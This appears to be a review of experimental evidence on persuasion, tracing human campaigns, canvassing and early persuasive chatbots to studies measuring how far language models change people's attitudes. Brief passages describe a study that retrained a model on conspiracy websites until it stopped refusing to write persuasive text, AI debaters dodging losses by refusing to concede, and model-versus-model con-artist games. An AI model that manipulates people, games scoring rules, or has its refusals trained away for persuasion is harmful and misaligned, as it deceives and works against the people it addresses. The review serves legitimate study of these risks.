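# How persuasive AI systems are: experimental evidence on changing beliefs and behavior

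## What counts as persuasion, and how well do people do it?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, favors or does with a message. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the middle of the twentieth century, and for most of that time the messages came from people, either in person or through texts and films they had made. AI systems can now also write arguments and hold whole conversations on their own. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) recounts warnings from scholars, governments and industry leaders that such systems could manipulate public opinion on a large scale. Researchers have responded with experiments that measure how persuasive these systems are.

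In most of the experiments, a persuader tries to change the mind of a persuadee. The persuasive effect is the average difference in outcome between people who were exposed to the persuasion and a randomly assigned control group who were not.

### Belief, attitude, intention, behavior

Suppose a health service wants a 50-year-old man to get a flu shot. He may believe that the shot lowers his risk of being hospitalized. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and evidence can support or contradict it. His attitude is how favorably he evaluates getting the shot. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define attitudes as overall evaluations of an object. Persuasion researchers usually measure them by asking how much someone agrees with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. An intention is a decision or self-instruction to act, such as "I will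 go to the pharmacy on Saturday." The behavior is getting the shot, which the pharmacy's records will show regardless of what he says in a survey.

Any of the four can change without the others. He may believe every statistic about the vaccine and still hate needles. Conner and Norman separate instrumental attitudes (whether something is healthy or worthwhile) from experiential ones (whether it is pleasant), and the experiential ones better predict whether people change what they do. A leaflet full of trial results could therefore change the man's belief without changing what he does on Saturday.

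A percentage point (pp) can mean one point on a 0 to 100 attitude scale or, when the outcome is an action such as voting, one person in a hundred. A 2 pp change in attitude is therefore a very different result from a 2 pp change in votes.

### What a language model is

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it produces sentences, essays or replies by repeating that prediction. There are two main ways to turn one into a persuader.

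Prompting means giving a model written instructions without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue that immigrants without legal status should pay in-state college tuition. Their prompt named the policy and asked for an eighth-grade reading level, signs of active listening and answers to likely counterarguments.

Post-training adjusts a model's parameters after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the replies they want. In preference optimization, they give it pairs of replies and make replies like the better one more probable. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, applied both methods to a small open model. They trained it first on persuasive arguments, then on pairs of arguments for the same claim,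 one of which had changed readers' views more. Post-training can also block persuasion. Their starting model had already been modified to refuse less, but it still refused requests for more persuasive text until the team trained it on pages from conspiracy websites.

### How people process a message, and how they resist it

In 1986, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means how much thought a person gives to a message. People on the central route weigh the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the length of the text. According to Lumen Learning's *Attitudes and Persuasion*, the route depends largely on a person's motivation and ability to think the message through. For example, a man whose brother was in hospital with flu last winter may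 study a flu vaccine's trial results if he has a quiet evening. If he is tired and scrolling, he may rely on the speaker's white coat instead.

According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes changed by the central route last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and predict behavior more reliably than those changed by the peripheral route. An attitude score taken a minute after reading cannot show which route changed a reader's mind. For example, a text full of figures might persuade one reader who checks them and another who is merely impressed by how many there are.

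The second theory is about people's knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics. Friestad and Wright (1994) pointed out in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories had ignored this knowledge. A shopper who hears "only two left at this price" may recognize the tactic and discount it. But Friestad and Wright also described people coping with a sales pitch by using it to refine their opinions of the product and the seller, so someone can recognize a pitch and still welcome the information. Later researchers have often read the model more narrowly, as predicting that people resist once they notice persuasive intent. Much work on influencer advertising, for example, assumes that a "sponsored" label will trigger this resistance. People's assumptions about what the persuader wants also matter in the model, and these are probably firmer for a car salesman than for a chatbot.

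### Campaigns and advertisements

Political campaigns are a demanding human benchmark, because professionals choose the message and the target and spend heavily on both. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments (randomized experiments in everyday settings) and added nine studies of their own. In the existing experiments, mail, calls, doorstep visits and advertisements in the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess was that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800.

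The new studies were meant to rule out the possibility that voters never noticed the message, because canvassers had spoken to them face to face. With those studies included, the average effect of personal contact on votes was 0.58 pp, and the interval still included zero. The canvassers were also competent, since the same organization had raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

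Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, near a general election, voters have a party label to go by and have already heard the competing arguments. Persuasion is easier without the label. Contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 pp on ballot measures and 4.5 pp in primaries, though the estimate for primaries is very uncertain. Contact can also work earlier in a campaign. Canvassing in Ohio in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 pp, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The zero estimate therefore applies to candidate choice at the end of a partisan contest, not to human persuasion in general.

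Advertisements do slightly better when people are made to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people in a national sample to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

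Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that the small average effect hid a few very persuasive advertisements or very persuadable groups. Attack and promotional advertisements worked about equally well, as did advertisements shown inside and outside battleground states. The largest favorable result in any one week was 0.43 of a scale point, according to the paper's *Errata*, but weekly samples of one or two thousand people will produce such figures by chance. If journals had published only the weeks with large effects, readers would have drawn mistaken conclusions about what makes an advertisement persuasive.

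### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The best-known evidence that people can durably change others' minds comes from a Miami study, *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), of 501 voters who answered the door to one of 56 canvassers. Some voters talked with the canvasser about recycling. Canvassers asked the others for their views on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when they had been judged for being different. The conversations took about ten minutes. Voters then answered surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit.

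The conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. Acceptance was still higher three months later. In the first two follow-up surveys, the groups did not differ in their support for the law. Once the researchers defined "transgender" in the question, the voters who had talked about the issue were 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to about 6 points out of 100. An attack advertisement then lowered support in both groups, but its effect had faded by the three-month survey, while the effect of the conversation remained.

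This is the pattern one would expect from the central route, and Broockman and Kalla designed the visits to make voters think hard. They noted, however, that their experiment could not prove that thinking hard was why the effect lasted.

A larger project came closer to showing which part of a conversation changes attitudes. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) ran three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, on immigrants without legal status, some voters heard arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. Others heard the same material and also exchanged personal stories with a canvasser who listened without judging. The arguments and corrections alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), and the effect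 lasted at least four months. The share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

Kalla and Broockman suggest that people resist persuasion because changing their minds means admitting an error and feeling open to manipulation, and that stories and patient listening make this less threatening. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the full conversation averaged 11 minutes and the shorter one 5, but their second experiment gave no sign that longer conversations worked better. The effect of 0.08 is half the 0.16 they calculate for the Miami study on the same basis, and a telephone version had an effect of 0.04. Good doorstep conversations persuade better than most campaign contact, but they leave the great majority of people's views roughly unchanged.

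### Two points, and who is listening

Effects of this size can decide an election. If a million voters split 51% to 49%, the result reverses when 20,000 of them, or 2%, switch from the leader to the other candidate, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands. The effects of many advertisements may add up, but the study could not say whether they do. A 2-point rise on an attitude scale need not change any votes, since everyone could move from 70 to 72 and vote as before.

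The arithmetic also assumes that the message reaches everybody. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message before accepting it. A survey experiment nearly guarantees the first step. In the advertising experiments, more than 90% of the people assigned to a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, but at home some of them might have missed it. The effect across a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect among those reached, and a survey experiment measures only the second of these.

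Even committed canvassers reach only a minority of the people they try to visit. In the immigration experiment, they tried to visit 7,870 people and reached 2,374, about 30%. A gain of 4 pp among the people who came to the door is therefore about 1.2 pp across the whole list, and everyone on that list had already been willing to fill in a survey. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that people were free to ignore. The advertisements appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times and had a very small effect on vote share in real precincts.

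Survey experiments differ from campaigns partly because their participants are a captive audience. Researchers also tend to question participants right after the message, far from an election and with no opponent responding, and they more often ask about issues than about candidates.

### From intention to action

Someone who accepts a message and decides to act may still do nothing. The standard evidence for this is *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Conner and Norman compare it with three similar analyses. All figures are in standard deviations.

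| Experiments pooled | What they changed first | Size of that change | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, various behaviors | Intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 25, exercise and diet | Intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 11, physical activity | Intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 87, health behaviors | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Behavior changed less than intentions every time, in one case only a third as much. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that statistical simulations show the same pattern. These are also the favorable cases, because the analyses excluded experiments that failed to change intentions. Webb and Sheeran looked separately at 15 of those failures and found that behavior changed by 0.20 even though intentions hardly changed (0.07). Some of the 0.36 change in behavior must therefore come from something other than intention, perhaps greater confidence or the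 removal of a practical obstacle.

The gap varies with the behavior. Among the experiments that changed attitudes, those that encouraged people to do more of something had larger effects on behavior than those that asked them to cut down, and a one-off act such as a cancer screening was easier to influence than a daily habit such as diet. The gap is also smaller when intentions are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. Persuasion that fades within a week may therefore change survey answers but have little effect on behavior.

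## What could persuasive machines do before large language models?

Before language models could hold a conversation, two groups of researchers worked on persuasive machines. Researchers in persuasive technology built systems designed to encourage people to quit smoking, get vaccinated or give to charity. The other group, in computational argumentation, wrote software to find, evaluate and produce arguments, and mostly measured how good the arguments were.

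### Reminders and tailored programs

The Gamification Research Network (2014) defines persuasive technology as technology used to influence people's psychological states and behavior. Much of the field's thinking comes from the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg. In *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009), Fogg proposed that people act only when they are motivated enough, able to act, and triggered to do so, all at the same time (he later called the trigger a prompt). A smoker who wants to quit and keeps nicotine gum in her desk may still smoke after lunch if nothing reminds her of the gum. Under this model, a designer who cannot find a better argument can make the behavior easier or time the reminder better. However, the model is hard to refute because one can blame any failure on whichever factor seems to have been missing.

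*Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?* (Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen, 2014) reviewed 95 empirical studies. *Systematic literature review of Internet interventions across health behaviors* (Hou, Charlery and Roberson, 2014) reviewed 38 articles on American programs for problems such as smoking, drinking and excess weight. The programs typically ran for 6 to 12 weeks and combined online information with weekly emails, goal setting and feedback tailored to the user.

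One of the clearest successes was txt2stop, a British text-message program for smokers who wanted to quit. According to *The cost-effectiveness of smoking cessation support delivered by mobile phone text messaging*, the trial randomly assigned 5,800 smokers to the program or a control group. The program sent five messages a day for five weeks, then three a week for another 26 weeks. After six months, chemical tests confirmed that 10.7% of the program group had quit, against 4.9% of the control group, or about one extra quitter for every 17 people who received the messages. Since everyone in the trial already wanted to quit, the messages probably helped people act on an intention more than they changed anyone's mind.

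Other programs did less well. *Social Media and Mobile Apps for Health Promotion in Australian Indigenous Populations* lists a palmtop computer program that did no better than ordinary support, and a video-message program whose trial recruited too few people to show whether it worked. *Comparing the Efficacy of an Identical, Tailored Smoking Cessation Intervention* summarizes a Cochrane review of 12 trials of phone-based support, which found that 1 in 11 smokers who received text messages had quit at six months, compared with 1 in 18 without a program. Users also often abandon self-monitoring tools, and many then return to their old habits.

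### The first persuasive chatbots

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 typed conversations between online workers as a first step toward building a chatbot that could ask for donations. They randomly chose one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children, and 54% of those asked donated.

The team sorted the persuaders' sentences in 300 of these conversations into ten strategies, such as emotional appeals and personal stories. Only practical information about how to donate was associated with significantly more donations overall, but this may be because people who had already decided to give asked for it. Nearly half of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate while chatting did not keep their promise: 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had said they would.

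Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, turned the dataset into a chatbot and tried it on 790 people. Each reply took three steps:

1. A classifier sorted the user's message into one of 14 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. It was right 62% of the time, or 84% once the team added handwritten rules.
2. A fixed agenda determined what came next: some questions, then appeals in a set order, starting with the charity's credibility.
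3. The program filled in the words. Questions came from templates. For appeals, it searched the human conversations for moments that resembled the current one and reused what a persuader had written there.

Of the chatbot's users, 45% donated. This is close to the human persuaders' 54%, but the figures come from separate studies, and neither had a control group that nobody tried to persuade. Some of these people might have donated anyway.

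Shi and colleagues also randomly named the chatbot either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". About a third of users thought it was human under either name, and those users were more likely to donate. But the researchers could not randomly assign that belief, and a smooth conversation might have led users both to think the chatbot was human and to donate.

Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021), in *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*, tested a simpler chatbot in France. Users could not type, so they picked questions from a menu and read prepared answers, which vaccine specialists had approved, according to CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* reports that the team compared 338 users with 305 people who read only a brief paragraph, and that vaccine refusals fell by 20%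 among the users. In absolute terms, the share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell by 7 percentage points, from 36% to 29%.

The users had read far more than the control group, so the benefit might have come from the information rather than the chatbot. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) tested whether choosing what to read, as chatbot users do, adds to the effect of the information. The study gave four short question-and-answer dialogues to each of 716 British adults who were against the vaccines or neutral. Half chose their dialogues, and the other half received a random selection. Across both groups, the share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44%, and choosing made no detectable difference. Similarly, an earlier chatbot about genetically modified food did no better than a page that showed all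 the same counterarguments at once. Brand and Stafford's study had no group that read nothing, so some of the 9-point drop may have had other causes, such as a wish to please the researchers.

Later trials provide weaker evidence that chatbots increase people's intention to get vaccinated. *Digital innovations in vaccination communication* cites a meta-analysis of five randomized trials of vaccine chatbots, only one of which used generative AI. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on intention, although chatbots have often improved knowledge and attitudes.

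### Finding arguments and scoring them

These chatbots could discuss only what their makers had prepared. Researchers in computational argumentation wanted software that could handle new topics, and they divided the work into small problems. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021) criticizes papers in the field for usually treating one such problem in isolation.

Argument mining means finding arguments in existing text. In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) define a claim as a concise statement that clearly takes a side on the topic. They define evidence as a single sentence that supports or contests the topic and indicates whether a claim is true, without being merely another claim. In a debate about preschool, "preschool keeps children out of trouble" is a claim, while a sentence reporting that children who attended preschool were arrested less often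 in a long-running study would be evidence.

Other researchers tried to score argument quality by asking large numbers of online workers what made an argument strong or weak, then training models to predict such judgments. The features they studied included politeness, grammar, factual accuracy and relevance to the topic, according to *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018). But a reader can rate an argument highly without changing their opinion. As *Changing Views* (2019) points out, nobody can tell which argument in a discussion changed someone's mind unless that person says so.

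### ChangeMyView and the delta

On one internet forum, people say when an argument has changed their view. ChangeMyView, a section of the website Reddit, opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Researchers later used it for a covert experiment with AI-written comments. A user posts an opinion, gives reasons in at least 500 characters, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, the user responds with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a public tally of who has earned the most.

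Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analyzed more than 20,000 of these discussions. Although the posters had asked to be challenged, about 70% did not change their view. Among posts that drew at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Newcomers also did better when they replied early, so the advantage was not just due to skilled regulars replying first. Some back-and-forth was associated with more success, but after five rounds a challenger had almost no chance of earning a delta.

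To study wording, the team paired each successful argument with an unsuccessful one against the same post. They kept the topic roughly constant by choosing the pair whose opening replies were most alike, measured by the share of the replies' distinct words that appeared in both. The winning arguments tended to be longer and calmer and to contain more links. They also used content words that were not in the original post, perhaps because they brought in new information.

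None of this predicted success very well. A model that used only the length of the opening replies picked the winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the overlap in vocabulary between each opening reply and the original post reached 65%. Predicting which posters would change their minds at all was even harder, and human judges did no better than chance.

Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features cause persuasion. Nobody randomly assigned the arguments, and a person who writes long replies with links may also know more about the subject. A delta is good evidence that someone felt persuaded, but it does not show how much their opinion changed or whether the change lasted.

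### Project Debater

In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a human champion live. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the topic, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes. Slonim and colleagues describe how the system produced its speeches.

**Retrieving arguments.** Before any debate, the system had split some 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them. Given a topic, it searched the index for likely claims and evidence, and neural networks ranked the results and estimated which side each one supported. It also searched related topics when that seemed useful. For a debate about America's two-party system, for example, it might also look for arguments about multi-party systems.

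**Adding general arguments.** Some arguments apply to many debates. For example, opponents of any proposed ban can warn of a black market. IBM's team wrote or edited a stock of such arguments, along with quotations and analogies, and the system selected those that fitted the topic.

To build a speech, the system removed repetition, grouped similar arguments, and gave each group a theme, such as poverty. It then chose the strongest material, arranged it in paragraphs according to a template, and read the result aloud with a speech synthesizer.

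The system prepared rebuttals by listing claims its opponent might make and finding a response to each. During the debate, it transcribed the opponent's speech, checked which of the expected claims had come up, and used the matching responses. Rebuttals made up only about 11% of its words.

On February 11, 2019, Project Debater argued in San Francisco that governments should subsidize preschool. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a former European university debating champion. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes would win. Nature Asia reported that the human side was judged the winner.

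The vote was a poor test of who argued better. Before the debate, 79% of the audience favored subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the room and Natarajan 87%. If each had persuaded one in ten of the people who did not already agree with them, Natarajan would have gained 8.7% of the audience and Project Debater 2.1%. A single debate also cannot separate the speaker's skill from the strength of the case.

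Slonim and colleagues therefore ran a broader evaluation on 78 topics. Fifteen online workers read each opening speech without knowing its origin and rated it from 1 to 5 as a speech in support of the topic. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method, including a version of the early language model GPT-2 that the team had trained to write speeches. It also scored higher than speeches the team had assembled from human-written arguments. Expert debaters scored slightly but significantly higher than Project Debater. Another test included a reply to a human opponent. On 50 of the 78 topics, raters gave Project Debater an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance", but the team had no full human performance to compare it with.

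These ratings measured the quality of written speeches. The raters imagined themselves in an audience, but the evaluation did not measure whether their own views changed, and someone who opposes preschool subsidies can still give the case for them a 5. The audience in San Francisco did report its opinions, but it heard one debate on one topic. Neither test gives a persuasive effect that can be compared with the results for canvassers or campaign advertisements.

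Most of the system's mistakes occurred because its components didn't take the whole debate into account. For example, it brought up livestock when debating whether to increase the use of artificial insemination, and talked at length about sports injuries when debating whether to stop subsidizing athletes. It also needed newspaper coverage of the subject. Its speeches on its worst topics were about half as long as those on its best.

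### What language models replaced

In 2021, Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could do all this, but Chen and colleagues soon got one model to argue a case and answer objections with only a written prompt. Prompted language models also replaced the donation chatbot's classifier, agenda and stock of reused sentences, and they do not need a list of strategies. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies in simulated conversations where nobody had told the model to persuade.

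Some of the older work remains useful. Project Debater took much of its evidence from newspaper articles, and specialists had approved the vaccine chatbot's answers. A language model can write a plausible sentence without a source, so designers who want reliable claims still have to supply documents or check the output. Someone also still has to build the system that contacts a smoker after lunch to remind her about her gum.

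It also still matters whether a study measures how persuasive an argument sounds or what it achieves. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. When online judges compared excerpts, the AI systems took the top nine places. The team also ranked the debaters by formal rules, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. A student came first in that ranking, and students and AI systems were mixed through the top ten. The formal ranking has a weakness, because each AI system judged whether it had conceded, so one could avoid losing by refusing to concede.

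## How is the persuasiveness of an AI system measured?

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from online survey experiments with the same basic design. Developers also test their own models, often using a second model in place of the person to be persuaded.

### A standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three such experiments in 2024 and 2025 with about 42,000 people in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. A participant went through these steps:

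1. **Recruitment.** The team found adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to pass a short writing test, and the consent form warned them that they might talk to an AI.
2. **Attitude before.** Each participant received one political issue at random, answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing.
3. **Random assignment.** Chance decided whether the participant would face a persuader or join the control group. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in attitudes comes from the persuasion or from luck.
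4. **Conversation.** A model argued for a set position for between two and ten turns. Participants could stop after two and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
5. **Attitude after.** The participant answered the same three questions again.
6. **Debriefing.** At this stage researchers explain what a study was for and correct anything misleading in it.
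7. **Follow-up.** In the first experiment, the team asked participants for their views again a month later.

The control group in these experiments had no persuasive conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something other than politics, so everyone spent time typing to a partner and only the persuasion differed.

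### Calculating the effect

Suppose an experiment produces these average attitudes (the figures are invented):

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 46 | 57 |
| Control conversation | 44 | 45.5 |

The first group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 1.5 points without any persuasion. The basic estimate of the persuasive effect is therefore the difference between the two groups afterwards, 57 − 45.5 = 11.5 points.

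This is slightly too high, because chance put more favorable people in the first group. Researchers usually correct for this with a regression, which amounts to:

effect = (57 − 45.5) − b × (46 − 44)

Here b is the average difference in final attitude between two people in the same group who started one point apart. If b is 0.8, the adjusted effect is 11.5 − 1.6 = 9.9 points.

The adjustment also lets a study manage with fewer people. Imagine a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. If final attitudes have a standard deviation of 25, the number of people needed in each group is:

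n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. But much of the spread in final attitudes existed before the conversation. If earlier and later attitudes correlate at 0.8, the earlier ones account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the later ones. Adjusting for them leaves only 36% as noise, so about 880 people per group are enough.

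A study needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large. Detecting a half-point difference between two versions of a chatbot would take about 14,000 people per version, even with the adjustment. A finding of "no significant difference" between two persuaders in a study of a few hundred people is therefore little evidence that they are equally persuasive.

### Points, percentages and odds

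An effect of 10 points means that the average attitude ended 10 points higher than in the control group. "50% more persuasive" compares two effects, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the smaller one. An AI that moves attitudes by 15 points instead of 10 is 50% more persuasive, but so is one that moves them by 0.3 points instead of 0.2. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models were 27% more persuasive than with a basic instruction, with an effect of 10.6 points instead of 8.3.

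Persuasion can also be measured in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who had role-played a language model being trained, as a lesson in how AI works, had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If 60% of people would otherwise have been persuaded, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting this by 42% gives 0.87, which means 46.5% are persuaded. The share persuaded has fallen by 13.5 percentage points, or a little over a fifth, so reading the result as "42% fewer people" almost doubles the effect.

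### Threats to a fair result

Participants who answer the same questions before and after hearing one side of an issue can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Anthropic, which used this design in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), acknowledged that some participants may have exaggerated their shifts to appear persuadable. Others may have stuck close to their first answer. A control conversation does not remove this problem, because it gives participants no position to go along with. The problem is smaller when a study compares two persuaders, because both groups can guess the aim. Lasting effects are also reassuring, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues still found a small effect five to ten months later, which they consider hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

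Unequal dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose a chatbot annoys 100 of its 1,000 users so much that they leave before the final questions. If the other 900 moved by 5 points and those 100 did not move at all, the true average is 4.5, but the study will report 5. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that dropout differed between conditions. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original attitude. Follow-ups usually lose far more people. In the later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2,782 of 4,055 persuadees returned, but the return rate was the same for people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human.

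Measured persuasiveness also depends on the choice of issue. Anthropic picked topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, because it expected those views to be easier to change. Its results may not apply to issues like abortion or immigration. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let champion debaters choose the issues they thought they could argue best. This favored the debaters, but it may also have raised the AI's scores.

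A person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points. This limit partly explains why Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. Two studies of the same chatbot could report very different effects just because one recruited more people who already agreed. Some researchers adjust for this by dividing each person's change by the largest change possible from their starting point.

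Finally, an AI can seem very persuasive if the people it is compared with are not. Anthropic got its human arguments from online participants with no particular expertise, although it promised a bonus to the most persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The best performers in the last three groups could win £1,000. All the recruits had to type, however, which is not how canvassers usually work.

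### Is attitude change the right thing to measure?

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that the field has reduced persuasion to short-term changes in attitude. They write about chatbots that counter false beliefs, but much of their criticism applies more widely. They accept that randomized trials can show that a chatbot caused a change, but object that trials seldom measure what participants think the chatbot is, how they imagine it works, whose interests they think it serves, or whether they would check what it tells them. Any of these could determine whether an argument succeeds.

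Their examples come from the published transcripts of a 2024 study in which the chatbot DebunkBot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Some of those who were not persuaded dismissed it as a naive machine that believed whatever it was told. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

An average effect can hide people who move away from the chatbot's position. If nine in ten participants move 10 points toward it and the tenth moves 10 points away, the average effect is still 8 points. Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations strengthened some people's beliefs. Transcripts of angry conversations cannot establish this, because they do not show what similar people would have believed without the conversation.

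They also question what these trials test. DebunkBot wrote about 1.4 million words of replies from one paragraph of instructions, every conversation was different, and a small change to the wording of the instructions might have made it persuade people differently. They want researchers to publish their prompts and model versions, try several wordings, read the transcripts, interview participants and follow them for longer.

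Some trials already do part of this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly varied the instructions among eight approaches and used 19 models, so their averages do not depend on one prompt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with participants months later and measured real-money donations in a separate experiment. Treatments also vary in trials that don't involve AI. The canvassers in Miami had a different conversation at every door, and the trial could still estimate the average effect of their visits. The critique is more convincing about explanation, because a trial can show that attitudes moved on average without showing why some people resisted.

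### How laboratories test their models

For Anthropic's 2024 study, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words for each of 56 claims. Claude models argued for the same claims under four sets of instructions, one of which allowed them to invent facts. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

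Anthropic used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, in place of a conventional control group. Participants' ratings hardly moved, which suggests that careless answers were not driving the results. This is weaker evidence that participants weren't trying to please the researchers, since someone might politely change their answer about space exploration but not about the freezing point of water. Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive of the models, did not differ significantly from the human writers, but this does not show that the two were equally persuasive.

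OpenAI built a test from the ChangeMyView forum. It collected replies that people had posted there, had its models answer the same kind of post, and asked human raters to score how persuasive the replies were. The resulting percentile is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply. A model at the 80th percentile would outscore a human reply four times in five, but this doesn't mean it would change 80% of minds. The raters were not the people who had posted the opinions. The human replies were also a modest standard, since most replies on the forum fail to change the poster's view.

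OpenAI has also used games between models, which *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes and adapts. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over some of its imaginary $100. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get the other to say a secret word without noticing the trick.

Public institutes also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute took part in both of the large British studies described above, which tested persuasion on people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead tested how well models persuade other models. It reports that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more persuasive than earlier generations. The researchers also developed countermeasures that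 reduced the shifts in the persuaded models' opinions by up to 62%, though shifts in people's opinions may differ.

### Simulated persuadees and AI judges

Tests without human participants are quick and cheap, and they can cover scams and deception that would be unethical to try on people. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, counted 30 automated methods in 27 papers. Many use a simulated persuadee, a model that takes part in the conversation and then outputs whether its position has changed. Others use an AI judge, which scores an argument without taking part in the conversation.

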